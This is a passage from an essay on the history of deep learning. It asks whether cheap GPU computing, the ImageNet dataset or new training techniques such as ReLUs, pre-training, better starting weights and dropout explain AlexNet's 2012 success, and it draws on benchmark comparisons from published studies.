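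The range of speedups in the 2009 study also needs explaining, because the study used a good maths library. Raina and colleagues attribute the biggest speedups to large matrices, which give the GPU more work to do in parallel. Their timings suggest that the speedup rose from 16 to 68 mainly because the CPU became much less efficient. When they moved from a network of 4.2 million weights to one of 37 million, nearly nine times as many, the GPU took 7.5 times as long and the CPU took 31 times as long. The CPU's loss of efficiency looks more like a software or memory problem than a limit on what the processor could calculate.

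Lee and colleagues at Intel set out to show that this was the usual pattern. They tuned code for 14 common types of calculation on both chips. The GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times as fast as Intel's Core i7-960, and it was slower on two of them. They said that many earlier studies had compared carefully optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code, or a fast graphics card with a laptop processor. The GPU did somewhat better than average on the operations that matter most for neural networks. It was 3.9 times as fast at multiplying matrices and 2.8 times as fast at convolution.

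Intel sold CPUs and had an obvious interest in this result, but its comparison favoured the GPU in one respect, by leaving out the time spent copying data to and from the card. Nvidia's spokesman Andy Keane complained, in Tom's Hardware's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs*, that it was unclear which programs Intel had run, but the paper lists and describes all 14. Keane was more convincing when he said the real myth was that any developer could easily get good performance from a CPU with several cores.

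In their 2010 study, the Swiss researchers Cireşan and colleagues considered using the CPU's vector instructions, which do four calculations at once, but decided that a fourfold gain was not enough. They also thought it was not easy to spread the work over several cores. If their CPU program used neither technique, adding both could in theory have made it up to 16 times as fast on a quad-core chip, reducing the GPU's advantage from 40-fold to 2.5-fold. In practice the advantage would probably have stayed larger than that, because their training method updated millions of weights after every image and so depended heavily on memory speed, where GPUs had a bigger lead. Even so, much of the reported speedup came from the GPU code being better optimized than the CPU code.

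For a research group, though, the useful comparison is between programs it can write in a reasonable time. Writing good GPU code was hard too, and Cireşan and colleagues called optimising CUDA code by hand "very time-consuming and error prone". By 2011 they needed to do less of this because Nvidia's newest cards had added a large shared cache, which made simple code fast enough. Moving to these cards was enough to make their convolutional program run two to three times as fast. AlexNet's GTX 580 cards belonged to the same generation, so some of the hardware it relied on was recent.

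### When a laboratory could have afforded the run

The table below uses these measurements to estimate roughly how long machines from each period would have needed to perform AlexNet's 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2005 figure is based on Steinkraus and colleagues' best result with 32-bit numbers, about 300 training images per second for a network with 800,000 weights. The two 2010 figures use the speeds Intel measured for matrix multiplication, which are higher than a complete training program would reach.

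| Machine | Speed sustained (FLOP/s) | Time for AlexNet's training |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260, 1989 | 250,000 | 60,000 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.07 trillion | 5 days |
| GeForce 6800 Ultra, 2005 | 1.4 billion | 11 years |
| Core i7-960, 2010 | 94 billion | 2 months |
| GTX 280, 2010 | 364 billion | 2 weeks |
| Two GTX 580s, 2012 | 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

In 2005 a researcher with a consumer graphics card could not have trained AlexNet, but a few years later the training would have taken a few weeks. The GTX 280 was about 260 times as fast as the 2005 card, a far larger increase than better chips alone would explain. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, or 10 to 30 in five years. Steinkraus and his co-authors admitted that their results were well below the speeds the manufacturers advertised, so a large part of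 the increase must have come from being able to program the cards properly.

Raina and colleagues were already using a GTX 280 in 2009, so enough computing power for AlexNet seems to have become affordable at about that time. The main reservation is memory, because their card had one gigabyte and AlexNet filled two cards with three gigabytes each. Cards with up to four gigabytes existed in 2009, but a group using ordinary gaming cards would have had to shrink the network or split it across more cards.

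By Intel's measurements, AlexNet's two GTX 580s did the work of about 11 well-programmed Core i7 processors, although Understanding AI writes that GPUs let the team train hundreds of times faster than a CPU could. GPUs made the work much cheaper and quicker, but by about 2010 a patient team could have trained AlexNet without them in two months or somewhat longer.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

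The 2010 paper by Cireşan and colleagues makes the strongest case that computing power was what neural networks lacked. They worked on MNIST, the standard benchmark of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. By then the best results came from complicated methods, such as combining neural networks with support vector machines or pre-training each layer without labels. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether these methods were necessary, or whether ordinary deep networks just needed more training time than anyone had given them.

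They used almost nothing new. Their networks were fully connected, without convolution or pooling, and had between two and nine hidden layers. The weights started as small random numbers, and the neurons used an S-shaped function from LeCun's 1998 paper. They trained the networks with plain backpropagation, updating the weights after every image and slowly reducing the step size. They did not use pre-training, ReLUs or dropout.

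To avoid overfitting, they altered the whole training set before each pass, so the network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice. They slightly rotated or slanted each digit, rescaled it, and distorted it to imitate uncontrolled hand movements. They rotated 1s and 7s less than the other digits, because too much rotation makes a 1 and a 7 look alike.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
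|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, and its second guess was right for 30 of those. The previous record was an error rate of 0.39%, a difference of only four digits, which is too few to show that the new network was better. It is more impressive that such a simple method matched the complicated ones. In 2003 other researchers had reached 0.70% using a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons. Larger networks and longer training halved that error with the same training algorithm people had used in the 1980s.

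The training times show why nobody had done this before. Cireşan and colleagues reported a 40-fold speedup on the GPU, so their best network would have needed more than six months on a CPU. They also wrote that processor cores were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST in the 1990s, so training would have taken more than ten years then. Better CPU code would shorten both times, as Intel's results suggest, but probably not enough to make the experiment attractive in 1998. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

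The hand-like distortions were an important ingredient newer than the algorithm, and came from the same 2003 work as the 0.70% network. They are easy to invent, but they only help if the computer can process an almost unlimited number of altered images. They worked partly because digits are flat and simple. A slightly bent 4 is still a 4, so distorting 60,000 examples could substitute for collecting millions.

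In the group's later experiments, this did not carry over easily to photographs. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* that a committee of similar networks lowered the MNIST error to 0.31%. But for NORB, a set of photographs of three-dimensional objects, the 2011 convolutional study found that rotating, slanting and bending the images seemed to make the networks worse at recognising new images.

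The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, are more informative. Shifting the images slightly during training reduced the error from 28.9% to 20.3%. The group then enlarged the network from 100 to 400 filters in each convolutional layer. A pass through the images took nearly eight times as long, and the error fell only to 19.5%. A network with 300 filters per layer achieved almost all of that gain. With 50,000 photographs, extra computing power soon stopped being useful, so the laboratory that made the best case for hardware on digits also produced evidence that hardware was not enough for harder images.

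### Google's cluster, and what cheap computing bought

In 2012 a few organisations had much more computing power than Hinton's group. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network that Google trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The network learned from 10 million unlabelled images and had nine layers and a billion connections, compared with AlexNet's 630 million connections. If the cores were about as fast as those of Intel's Core i7, the cluster's top speed was around 130 times that of AlexNet's two graphics cards.

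The network was designed to test whether a computer could learn to detect things like faces without labels, so it did not compete directly with AlexNet. But it shows that a company could buy enough computing power for a network of AlexNet's size without using GPUs. It also shows that a hundred times the hardware did not by itself lead to AlexNet's result. Google's researchers had used that hardware with a different method and a different kind of data.

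A year later, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates and colleagues (2013) distinguished two ways to build larger networks: "scaling out" by adding more machines, as Google had done, and "scaling up" by putting GPUs in each machine. Their GPU system could train a network about the size of Google's on three machines in a couple of days. As with ASCI Red, the main difference was in who could afford the computation.

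Cheap hardware also let researchers run more experiments. They choose many of a convolutional network's settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters, by trial and error, and a single result can be misleading. When Cireşan and colleagues trained the same NORB network repeatedly with different random starting weights, the best version got 1.7% of the test images wrong and the worst 3.7%, so a researcher who ran only the worst might have abandoned a good design.

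They found this out because they were able to train that network 100 times. Each run needed five passes through the data, at 35 minutes per pass on a GPU, so all 100 runs took about 12 days of computing, which they could divide among four cards. Their CPU program took more than 35 hours per pass, so the same experiment would have taken one processor two years. Even if tuned code had cut that to a few months, few people would have spent that long repeating an experiment that had already worked.

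At five and a half days per run, Krizhevsky's two GPUs could train AlexNet about 66 times in a year, while a single well-programmed CPU could have trained it six times.

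## The data record: labelled images and what rival methods did with them

Krizhevsky's GPUs would have been much less useful without a large supply of labelled photographs. Cireşan's group had already run short of images with CIFAR-10, where a much bigger network barely lowered the error. The ImageNet contest offered about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. If data explains why deep learning succeeded in 2012, a million labelled photographs should have been hard to collect much earlier. Other methods' results on the same photographs should show how much those methods could gain from data alone.

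### Image collections before ImageNet

In the 2000s, computer vision researchers worked with thousands or tens of thousands of labelled images. Fei-Fei Li built Caltech-101, one of the standard collections, during her doctorate. Understanding AI reports that she found candidate pictures with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, had more pictures but only 20 classes, and LabelMe provided outlines of the objects in each picture.

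| Collection | Year | Labelled images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2004 | 9,000 | 101 |
| LabelMe | 2005 | 30,000 to 37,000 | about 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 50,000 for training | 10 |
| PASCAL VOC | 2010 edition | 19,737 | 20 |
| ImageNet, first version | 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 1.26 million for training | 1,000 |

The two figures for LabelMe come from ImageNet's creators. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, counted 30,000 images, and Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides on the project's history, gave 37,000. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that LabelMe had "hundreds of thousands", which would still be far fewer than the contest set had. The contest set also had many more images per class, averaging more than 1,200, while researchers using Caltech-101 usually trained on 15 to 30.

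Some larger collections existed, but they had serious defects. By 2008, Tiny Images contained 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square. They were collected by sending words to image search engines, and the results were not checked. Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 25% of the pictures showed what their labels said. Players of an online guessing game, ESP, labelled millions of images, but only 60,000 were public. They also worked against the clock and tended to choose general words, such as "bird" rather than "sparrow".

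ImageNet's advantage was therefore a combination of size, detail and accuracy. Deng and colleagues tested how much accuracy mattered with a very simple method, which classifies a new image by counting the labels of the 100 stored images most similar to it. It recognised animals better with the checked images than with the raw search results. A different method that used the full-resolution pictures did substantially better still.

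### How Li's group built ImageNet

Li's group took its list of categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure* dates the start of work on WordNet to 1985.

The group then collected candidate pictures from the web. A poster by ImageNet (2009) lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as the search engines. Only about 10% of search results were correct, so a category needed around 10,000 candidates to yield 500 to 1,000 good pictures. But a search engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query. To get more, the group added words from higher up the hierarchy, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

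People had to check the candidates, and Li and Deng's slides give the group's original estimate of how long this would take:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

Li had planned to use Princeton undergraduates to label the images. She then considered having algorithms do part of the work, but a machine-labelled dataset can only be as good as the best algorithms of its time. The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which KubeDojo dates to November 2005. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. Understanding AI, which draws on Li's memoir, reports that the work was originally expected to take more than 18 years and that Mechanical Turk cut this to two.

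Each worker saw a definition and some pictures, and marked the pictures that matched. Several workers voted on every picture. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but people disagree about which cats are Burmese, so the group first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category. It used their votes to decide how many the remaining pictures needed. When other people checked a sample of 80 categories at each level of the hierarchy, 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled.

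A well-funded project could have paid people to check the images for AlexNet's 1,000 categories without Mechanical Turk, so the estimate of 19 years can mislead readers about why nobody had made such a dataset before. That estimate covers 40,000 categories and assumes one person working without ever stopping, which equals about 83 years of full-time work. By the same formula, checking the candidates for 1,000 categories would take about 4,200 hours, or two people working for a year. Two images per second is optimistic and hard categories needed extra votes, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would have taken one person about 20 years of full-time work.

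Finding the photographs was probably a bigger obstacle than labelling them. A thousand categories required roughly ten million candidate images. Deng and colleagues said Flickr had more than three billion photographs in 2009, but nothing like Flickr existed in the 1990s. Understanding AI claims that collecting the images would have been "hugely expensive" before Google and Mechanical Turk. That claim is therefore more convincing about finding the images than about labelling them.

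By the mid-2000s, image search was good enough that Li had used it for Caltech-101, so someone could perhaps have built a dataset as large as the contest's a few years before 2009. Few people thought it was worth doing. In 2007 a mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far", and others doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images.

### The contest as a natural experiment

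Because every team had the same training images, the contest works as a natural experiment on their methods. The winning error in each year is only a rough measure of the field's progress because the classes changed, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* treats it as a fair one. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and replaced 90 with dog breeds in 2012.

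The 2010 test set allows a cleaner comparison. The organisers later published its labels, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton could test AlexNet on the same classes and images as the earlier methods. They report these results in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*:

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Best later result with Fisher vectors | 45.7% | 25.7% |
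| AlexNet | 37.5% | 17.0% |

The best Fisher vector system had a top-5 error 2.5 percentage points lower than the 2010 winner's, and AlexNet's was another 8.7 points lower. AlexNet's lead was slightly larger in 2012, when the organisers kept the test labels secret, so no team could see them and adjust its method to suit them, even unintentionally. The images alone were clearly not enough for hand-designed features to match AlexNet's result.

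Perhaps the other teams just needed more time to learn how to use so much data. The top-5 errors of four teams that competed more than once give some support to this idea, but not much:

| Team | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | 36.0% | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| Xerox Research Centre Europe | 33.6% | 25.8% | 27.1% | – |
| University of Amsterdam | – | 31.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
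| University of Oxford | – | – | 27.0% | 15.2% |

Tokyo cut its error by 18 points in two years, so there was a lot to learn. By 2012, however, Tokyo, Oxford, Xerox and Amsterdam all had error rates between 26% and 30%. They seem to have been nearing a limit, although two years is a short time to judge from.

The results from 2013 are better evidence that the method made the difference. The classes and test images were the same as in 2012, but the vast majority of entrants now used convolutional networks. Amsterdam and Oxford both adopted them and roughly halved their errors. Neither the images nor special talent in Toronto can explain this improvement, because the same laboratories were working with the same data. Toronto had published its GPU code by then, which must have made the switch easier.

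The contest results don't show how well a convolutional network would have done with far fewer photographs, because none of the teams had fewer. They also don't show how much the network's design contributed apart from the ReLUs, dropout and GPU code used with it.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also tested AlexNet, with one extra layer, on a 2009 version of ImageNet with 8.9 million images in 10,184 classes, using half the images for training. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, about a third lower than the best published result of 60.9%. On the 2010 contest set, AlexNet's error was also about a third lower than the best Fisher vector result. The relative gap was therefore about the same on the larger set, but this is only weak evidence against Dotan and Milli's suggestion that convolutional networks gain more from additional data than their rivals do. The larger set mostly added classes, and it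 had only about 440 training images in each, roughly a third as many as the contest.

In the other experiment, they trained a network with an extra layer on all 15 million images and then adjusted it for the 2012 contest. Its error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a standard AlexNet, so twelve times as many images and an extra layer together lowered the error by only 1.6 points. For a network of about that size, the first 1.2 million photographs had already provided most of the benefit of having more data.

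### Speech recognition had its data earlier

Speech recognition researchers had standard collections of labelled recordings from the early 1990s, but deep networks succeeded in the field only between about 2009 and 2012. The first clear sign of that success was the network that Hinton's students trained in 2009. This gap of more than 15 years makes it very unlikely that labelled data was the last thing missing.

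That network relied on CUDA and unsupervised pre-training, both recent developments, so we cannot tell from its success whether faster chips or better training mattered more. According to Understanding AI, Hinton was surprised by how good the results were, which suggests that even he had not simply been waiting for a fast enough chip.

Hinton described the speech data both as a "little" database and as millions of examples, and both descriptions can be true. Speech systems usually classify very short slices of sound, about a hundred per second, so one hour of recordings can supply 360,000 training examples, whereas a photograph in the ImageNet contest supplied one label. A modest speech collection could therefore be large enough for a neural network when the standard photograph collections were still too small.

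The dates in speech recognition and computer vision fit the explanation that deep learning needed both data and computing power to succeed. Speech researchers had the data by the 1990s and affordable GPUs by about 2009, and their first success came that year. Vision researchers had the same GPUs but did not get the contest's images until 2010, and the dates do not explain the two further years before AlexNet. The comparison is limited evidence, though, because the speech network beat the best earlier system by only 1.4 points, a much smaller advance than AlexNet's.

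### What ImageNet added on other tasks

Researchers at the 2012 contest workshop argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to other problems. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) tested this on object detection, where a program has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. The tests used the PASCAL VOC benchmark, where progress had been slow since 2010.

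The R-CNN system starts with an older algorithm that suggests about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. It stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size, and a network of AlexNet's design converts the region into 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier for each class then uses those numbers to score the region.

PASCAL had too few labelled objects to train such a large network well, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it on the ImageNet contest images. This step is called supervised pre-training. It uses labels from a different task, whereas Hinton's earlier pre-training used none. The team then replaced the network's last layer and continued training on PASCAL in smaller steps, which is called fine-tuning.

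Detection is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is averaged over the classes and rises when a program finds more of the objects or draws fewer wrong boxes. On PASCAL VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 53.7%, while a system that used the same suggested regions but hand-designed features scored 35.1%. R-CNN's final step, which adjusted the boxes, accounted for about 3.5 points of the difference, which leaves an improvement of about 15 points.

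R-CNN changed the type of model as well as the data, so this improvement does not measure ImageNet's contribution alone. Girshick and colleagues also found that fine-tuning added 8 points on the 2007 edition, but that gain came from further training on PASCAL. They did not report results for the same system without ImageNet.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, supplied that comparison. They trained R-CNN's network in three ways, first with the 13,000 labelled boxes in the 2007 edition and then with 37,000 boxes from two editions:

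| Training of the network | 13,000 boxes | 37,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL only, from random weights | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| ImageNet only | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, then fine-tuning on PASCAL | 54.1% | 59.2% |

Adding more than a million ImageNet photographs raised the score by 13.4 points with the smaller set of PASCAL boxes and by 6.9 points with the larger set. Nearly tripling the number of boxes helped almost as much as adding the photographs.

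The network that scored 40.7% learned from about 5,000 photographs, all available since 2007. The leading older type of detector, which used hand-designed features, scored 33.7% on the same test. So at least on this task, a convolutional network could beat a strong established method without a million labelled images.

Doing this in 2007 would not necessarily have been easy. The network's design, including ReLUs and dropout, came from Toronto's work on ImageNet. R-CNN also got more training examples from a small number of photographs by counting every suggested region that sufficiently overlapped an object. A different detection system with the same network design, also trained from random weights on PASCAL, scored only 30.5%.

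A small dataset was not enough to train a large network to make finer distinctions. *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets* (2014) describes training an AlexNet-sized network on fewer than 6,000 photographs of birds. It identified species with 10.9% accuracy when trained from random weights and 57.0% when pre-trained on ImageNet. Both versions learned their training photographs almost perfectly, so the problem was overfitting. When the researchers cropped and aligned the photographs to show only the head, the version without ImageNet reached 54.7%. Cropping and aligning made up for much of the missing data, although the pre-trained version still did far better, at 78.6%.

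### Longer training as a substitute for ImageNet

By 2018 pre-training on ImageNet was standard practice in computer vision. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, questioned whether it was necessary. They trained object detectors on COCO, a newer collection with about 118,000 training photographs, and compared networks that started from random weights with those that started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

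After the usual 180,000 training steps, the network trained without ImageNet scored 36.8%, against 40.3% for the network pre-trained on it. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3% and 41.1%. He and colleagues argued that the longer training was fair because the pre-trained network had already made about a hundred passes through the ImageNet photographs. Earlier comparisons had ignored those passes, which made training from random weights look worse than it was.

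They repeated the experiment with fewer photographs, choosing the training settings to suit the pre-trained network:

| COCO photographs | From random weights | From ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| 35,000 | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 10,000 | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| 3,500 | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 9.9% |

COCO's scoring is stricter than PASCAL's, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that pre-training on ImageNet was a "historical workaround" for researchers who did not have enough data or computing power for the task they cared about.

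That is a good argument against needing ImageNet in particular, but a weaker one against needing a lot of labels. COCO photographs contain about seven labelled objects each, so the full training set has around 830,000, not far short of the 1.2 million labels in the ImageNet contest. The smallest set on which networks starting from random weights matched pre-trained ones had about 70,000 labelled objects, and the next smaller set had about 25,000. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained on 15,000 PASCAL VOC photographs, which average 2.3 objects each, or about 35,000 in total. There, the network without ImageNet reached 77.6% and the pre-trained one 82.7%, even though the first trained for eight times as many steps.

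He and colleagues also had methods that the Toronto team did not. Their main networks needed newer normalisation methods, which keep the signals between layers in a range where training works. An older, shallower design trained without them, reaching 35.2% against 35.6% with ImageNet, but it relied on a 2015 method for choosing the initial weights. They trained all the models on eight GPUs.

Extra computing power and better methods could therefore replace ImageNet once a task had several tens of thousands of labelled objects of its own, but they could not make up for a general shortage of labels. Even with the best training available in 2018, reducing COCO from 118,000 photographs to 10,000 cut the score from about 41% to 26%, with or without ImageNet.

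## Experiments that change the training method or remove one ingredient

The object detectors trained without ImageNet pre-training in 2018 relied on ways of normalising signals and choosing initial weights that Krizhevsky did not have in 2012. Researchers had been working on such techniques since 2006, and they usually tested a technique by training a network with and without it. These experiments show how much a technique helped when the data and hardware stayed the same. Some also help indicate whether AlexNet could have won without the technique being tested.

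### Why deep networks were hard to train

Most neural networks before 2010 used one of two S-shaped functions. The sigmoid turns a neuron's summed input x into an output between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope of the sigmoid function σ(x) is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), which peaks at 0.25 when x = 0. At x = 5 the neuron is saturated, meaning its output is close to the maximum, and the slope is below 0.007.

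The slope matters because backpropagation multiplies by it at every layer. Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, a set of lecture slides, writes the step from one layer down to the next as:

∂E/∂x(l) = Wᵀ (σ′(s) ⊙ ∂E/∂x(l+1))

Here x(l) is the list of outputs of layer l, W holds the weights between the two layers, s is the list of summed inputs to the upper layer, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Leaving the weights aside, each layer of sigmoids reduces the error signal to at most a quarter of its size. AlexNet had seven hidden layers, so sigmoids would have reduced the signal to at most 0.25^7, or about 0.00006, of its original size. The lowest layer, which has to learn to detect edges, would have received almost no signal. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so the signal passes through it unchanged, however many layers there are.

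Large weights can make up for small slopes, but the usual starting weights were small and made the problem worse. By a calculation in Glorot and Bengio's *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), these weights shrank the signal by about another 40% at each layer. Over seven layers of sigmoids, the two effects together would leave about a millionth of the signal.

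The other S-shaped function, tanh, runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at its centre, so it weakens the signal much less unless the neurons saturate. LeCun's convolutional networks of the 1990s used a scaled version of tanh. In 2010 Cireşan's group used the same function to train fully connected networks with up to nine hidden layers by plain backpropagation. Vanishing gradients made deep networks hard to train, but they can't be the whole reason nobody built AlexNet earlier.

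### Pre-training one layer at a time

In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh published a way around the problem in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. They trained the layers one at a time from the bottom up and used the labels only at the top layer, so no error signal had to travel down through the whole network.

Each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with a set of feature detectors that switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the image. The machine then reconstructs the image from the detectors that are on. Learning compares the real images with the reconstructions, by a rule that Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, give as:

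change in w = ε × (⟨vh⟩ for real images − ⟨vh⟩ for reconstructions)

Here w is the weight between pixel v and detector h, ε is a small step size, and ⟨vh⟩ is how often the pixel and the detector are on together. If the reconstructions have the same statistics as the real images, the two terms cancel and the weights stop changing. The outputs of the trained detectors then become the training data for the next layer.

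The 2006 network had layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons and learned the MNIST digits without built-in information about which pixels were neighbours. Each layer took a few hours to train on a 3 GHz processor, and the whole process took about a week, including a long final adjustment of all the layers together. The network got 1.25% of the test digits wrong, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.51% for the best network trained by ordinary backpropagation, which had two hidden layers.

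That is a difference of 26 digits out of 10,000. The same paper lists an error of 0.95% for LeNet-5, LeCun's 1998 convolutional network, and 0.4% for a convolutional network trained on distorted copies of the digits. Both had the advantage of a design that used information about which pixels were neighbours, but their results show that convolutional networks did not need pre-training to do well.

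Hinton and colleagues also argued that learning to model images lets a network learn more weights without overfitting. A label constrains the weights by only the few bits needed to name the class, while an image contains many more bits. By this argument, pre-training partly substituted for labels, and it required extra computation.

AlexNet was trained on more than a million labelled images without pre-training, so pre-training was not technically necessary for its success. It may still have helped indirectly by drawing attention back to deep networks. *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (Sutskever, Martens and colleagues, 2013) dates that renewed attention from the 2006 work on pre-training.

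### Choosing better starting weights

Glorot and Bengio studied why ordinary backpropagation did so badly on deep networks that started from random weights. In sigmoid networks, they saw the outputs of the top hidden layer fall to nearly zero soon after training began. A network with four hidden layers recovered slowly, but one with five never recovered.

Their explanation is that the lower layers at first produce random features that do not help to identify the image. The network can reduce its error by ignoring these features, so backpropagation pushes the top layer's outputs towards zero. The tanh curve is steepest at zero, so learning can continue. An output of zero is at the flat end of the sigmoid curve, so little of the error signal reaches the lower layers.

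They also worked out how large the starting weights should be. If a neuron has n inputs and the weights have variance Var(W), each layer multiplies the variance of the signals by about n × Var(W), as long as the neurons stay in the steep part of the curve. The usual practice was to draw each weight evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes this product one third. After five layers the variance is 1/243 of what it was, and a typical signal is about a sixteenth of its original size. To keep signals the same size, the product should be 1. On the way up, n is the number of neurons in the layer below, and on the way down it is the number in the layer above, so Glorot and Bengio compromised:

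Var(W) = 2 / (n below + n above)

They compared the old and new weights in fully connected networks with five hidden layers. The table gives the test errors:

| Neuron and starting weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new weights | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

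The drawn shapes were triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, which a computer generated in unlimited numbers. On these shapes, the new starting weights cut the error by more than 11 percentage points. On the two sets of photographs, the improvement was three points or less, and the networks still got most of the pictures wrong. For photographs, the design of the network mattered far more than its starting weights. The convolutional networks that Cireşan's group trained a year later had an error of about 20% on CIFAR-10.

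Glorot and Bengio also trained a tanh network with the new weights on only 100,000 shapes. Its error was 50.5%, compared with 15.6% when the supply of shapes was unlimited. The additional examples reduced the error about three times as much as the better starting weights did.

AlexNet did not use the new formula. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton drew all its starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the fourth convolutional layer, where each neuron has 1,728 inputs, this makes n × Var(W) about 0.17, even smaller than under the old practice. They partly compensated by starting the added constants in several layers at 1, which gave the ReLUs positive inputs and sped up early learning. Good starting weights became more important as networks got deeper. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived a version of the formula for ReLUs and used it to train extremely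 deep networks from scratch.

### Replacing the S-shaped function

Nair and Hinton compared ReLUs with an older type of neuron on a version of NORB that shows photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds. The older neurons were binary and switched on with a probability given by the sigmoid. Each network had one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons.

| Type of neuron | Random starting weights | Pre-trained |
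|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| ReLU | 17.8% | 16.5% |

The ReLU network without pre-training made fewer errors than the older kind of network with pre-training, so a small change to one formula reduced errors slightly more than an extra stage of training did. But Nair and Hinton also list a convolutional network from 2007 with an error rate of only 7.2%. It had the advantage of larger images than theirs, which they had shrunk to 32 pixels square. As with the starting weights, the convolutional design seems to have made a bigger difference than the improvement in training.

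Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with tanh on four collections of images, using networks with two or three hidden layers:

| Collection | Training images | ReLU | ReLU, pre-trained | Tanh | Tanh, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 1.43% | 1.20% | 1.57% | 1.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50.9% | 50.0% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
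| NORB | 233,000 | 16.4% | 16.5% | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| Distorted characters | 82 million | 32.6% | 32.9% | 36.5% | 35.9% |

With ReLUs, pre-training helped a little on the two small collections and not at all on the two large ones. In another of their experiments, they gave a ReLU network labels for only a small part of NORB, and pre-training on all the images helped a lot. The benefit shrank as they added labels and disappeared once every image was labelled, but tanh networks continued to benefit. By 2011 there was good evidence that a network with ReLUs and enough labels could do without pre-training. The Toronto team trained AlexNet without it a year later.

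One worry about ReLUs was that an inactive neuron has a slope of zero and so blocks the error signal. Glorot and colleagues tested this with a smooth version of the function, log(1 + e^x), whose slope is never zero. It did worse than the ReLU on NORB without pre-training, with an error of 17.7%. They suggested that the zeros do no harm as long as some neurons in each layer are active, because the signal can pass through them.

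ReLUs also improved speech recognition. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) trained networks on 300 hours of telephone conversations without pre-training, and ReLUs lowered the word error rate by two percentage points compared with sigmoids. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* found that replacing sigmoids with ReLUs made it possible to train very deep speech networks from random weights.

### Dropout and the margin of victory

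ReLUs and better starting weights help a network fit its training images, but AlexNet also tended to fit them too closely. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so the labels of 1.2 million images supplied about 12 million bits for setting the network's 60 million parameters.

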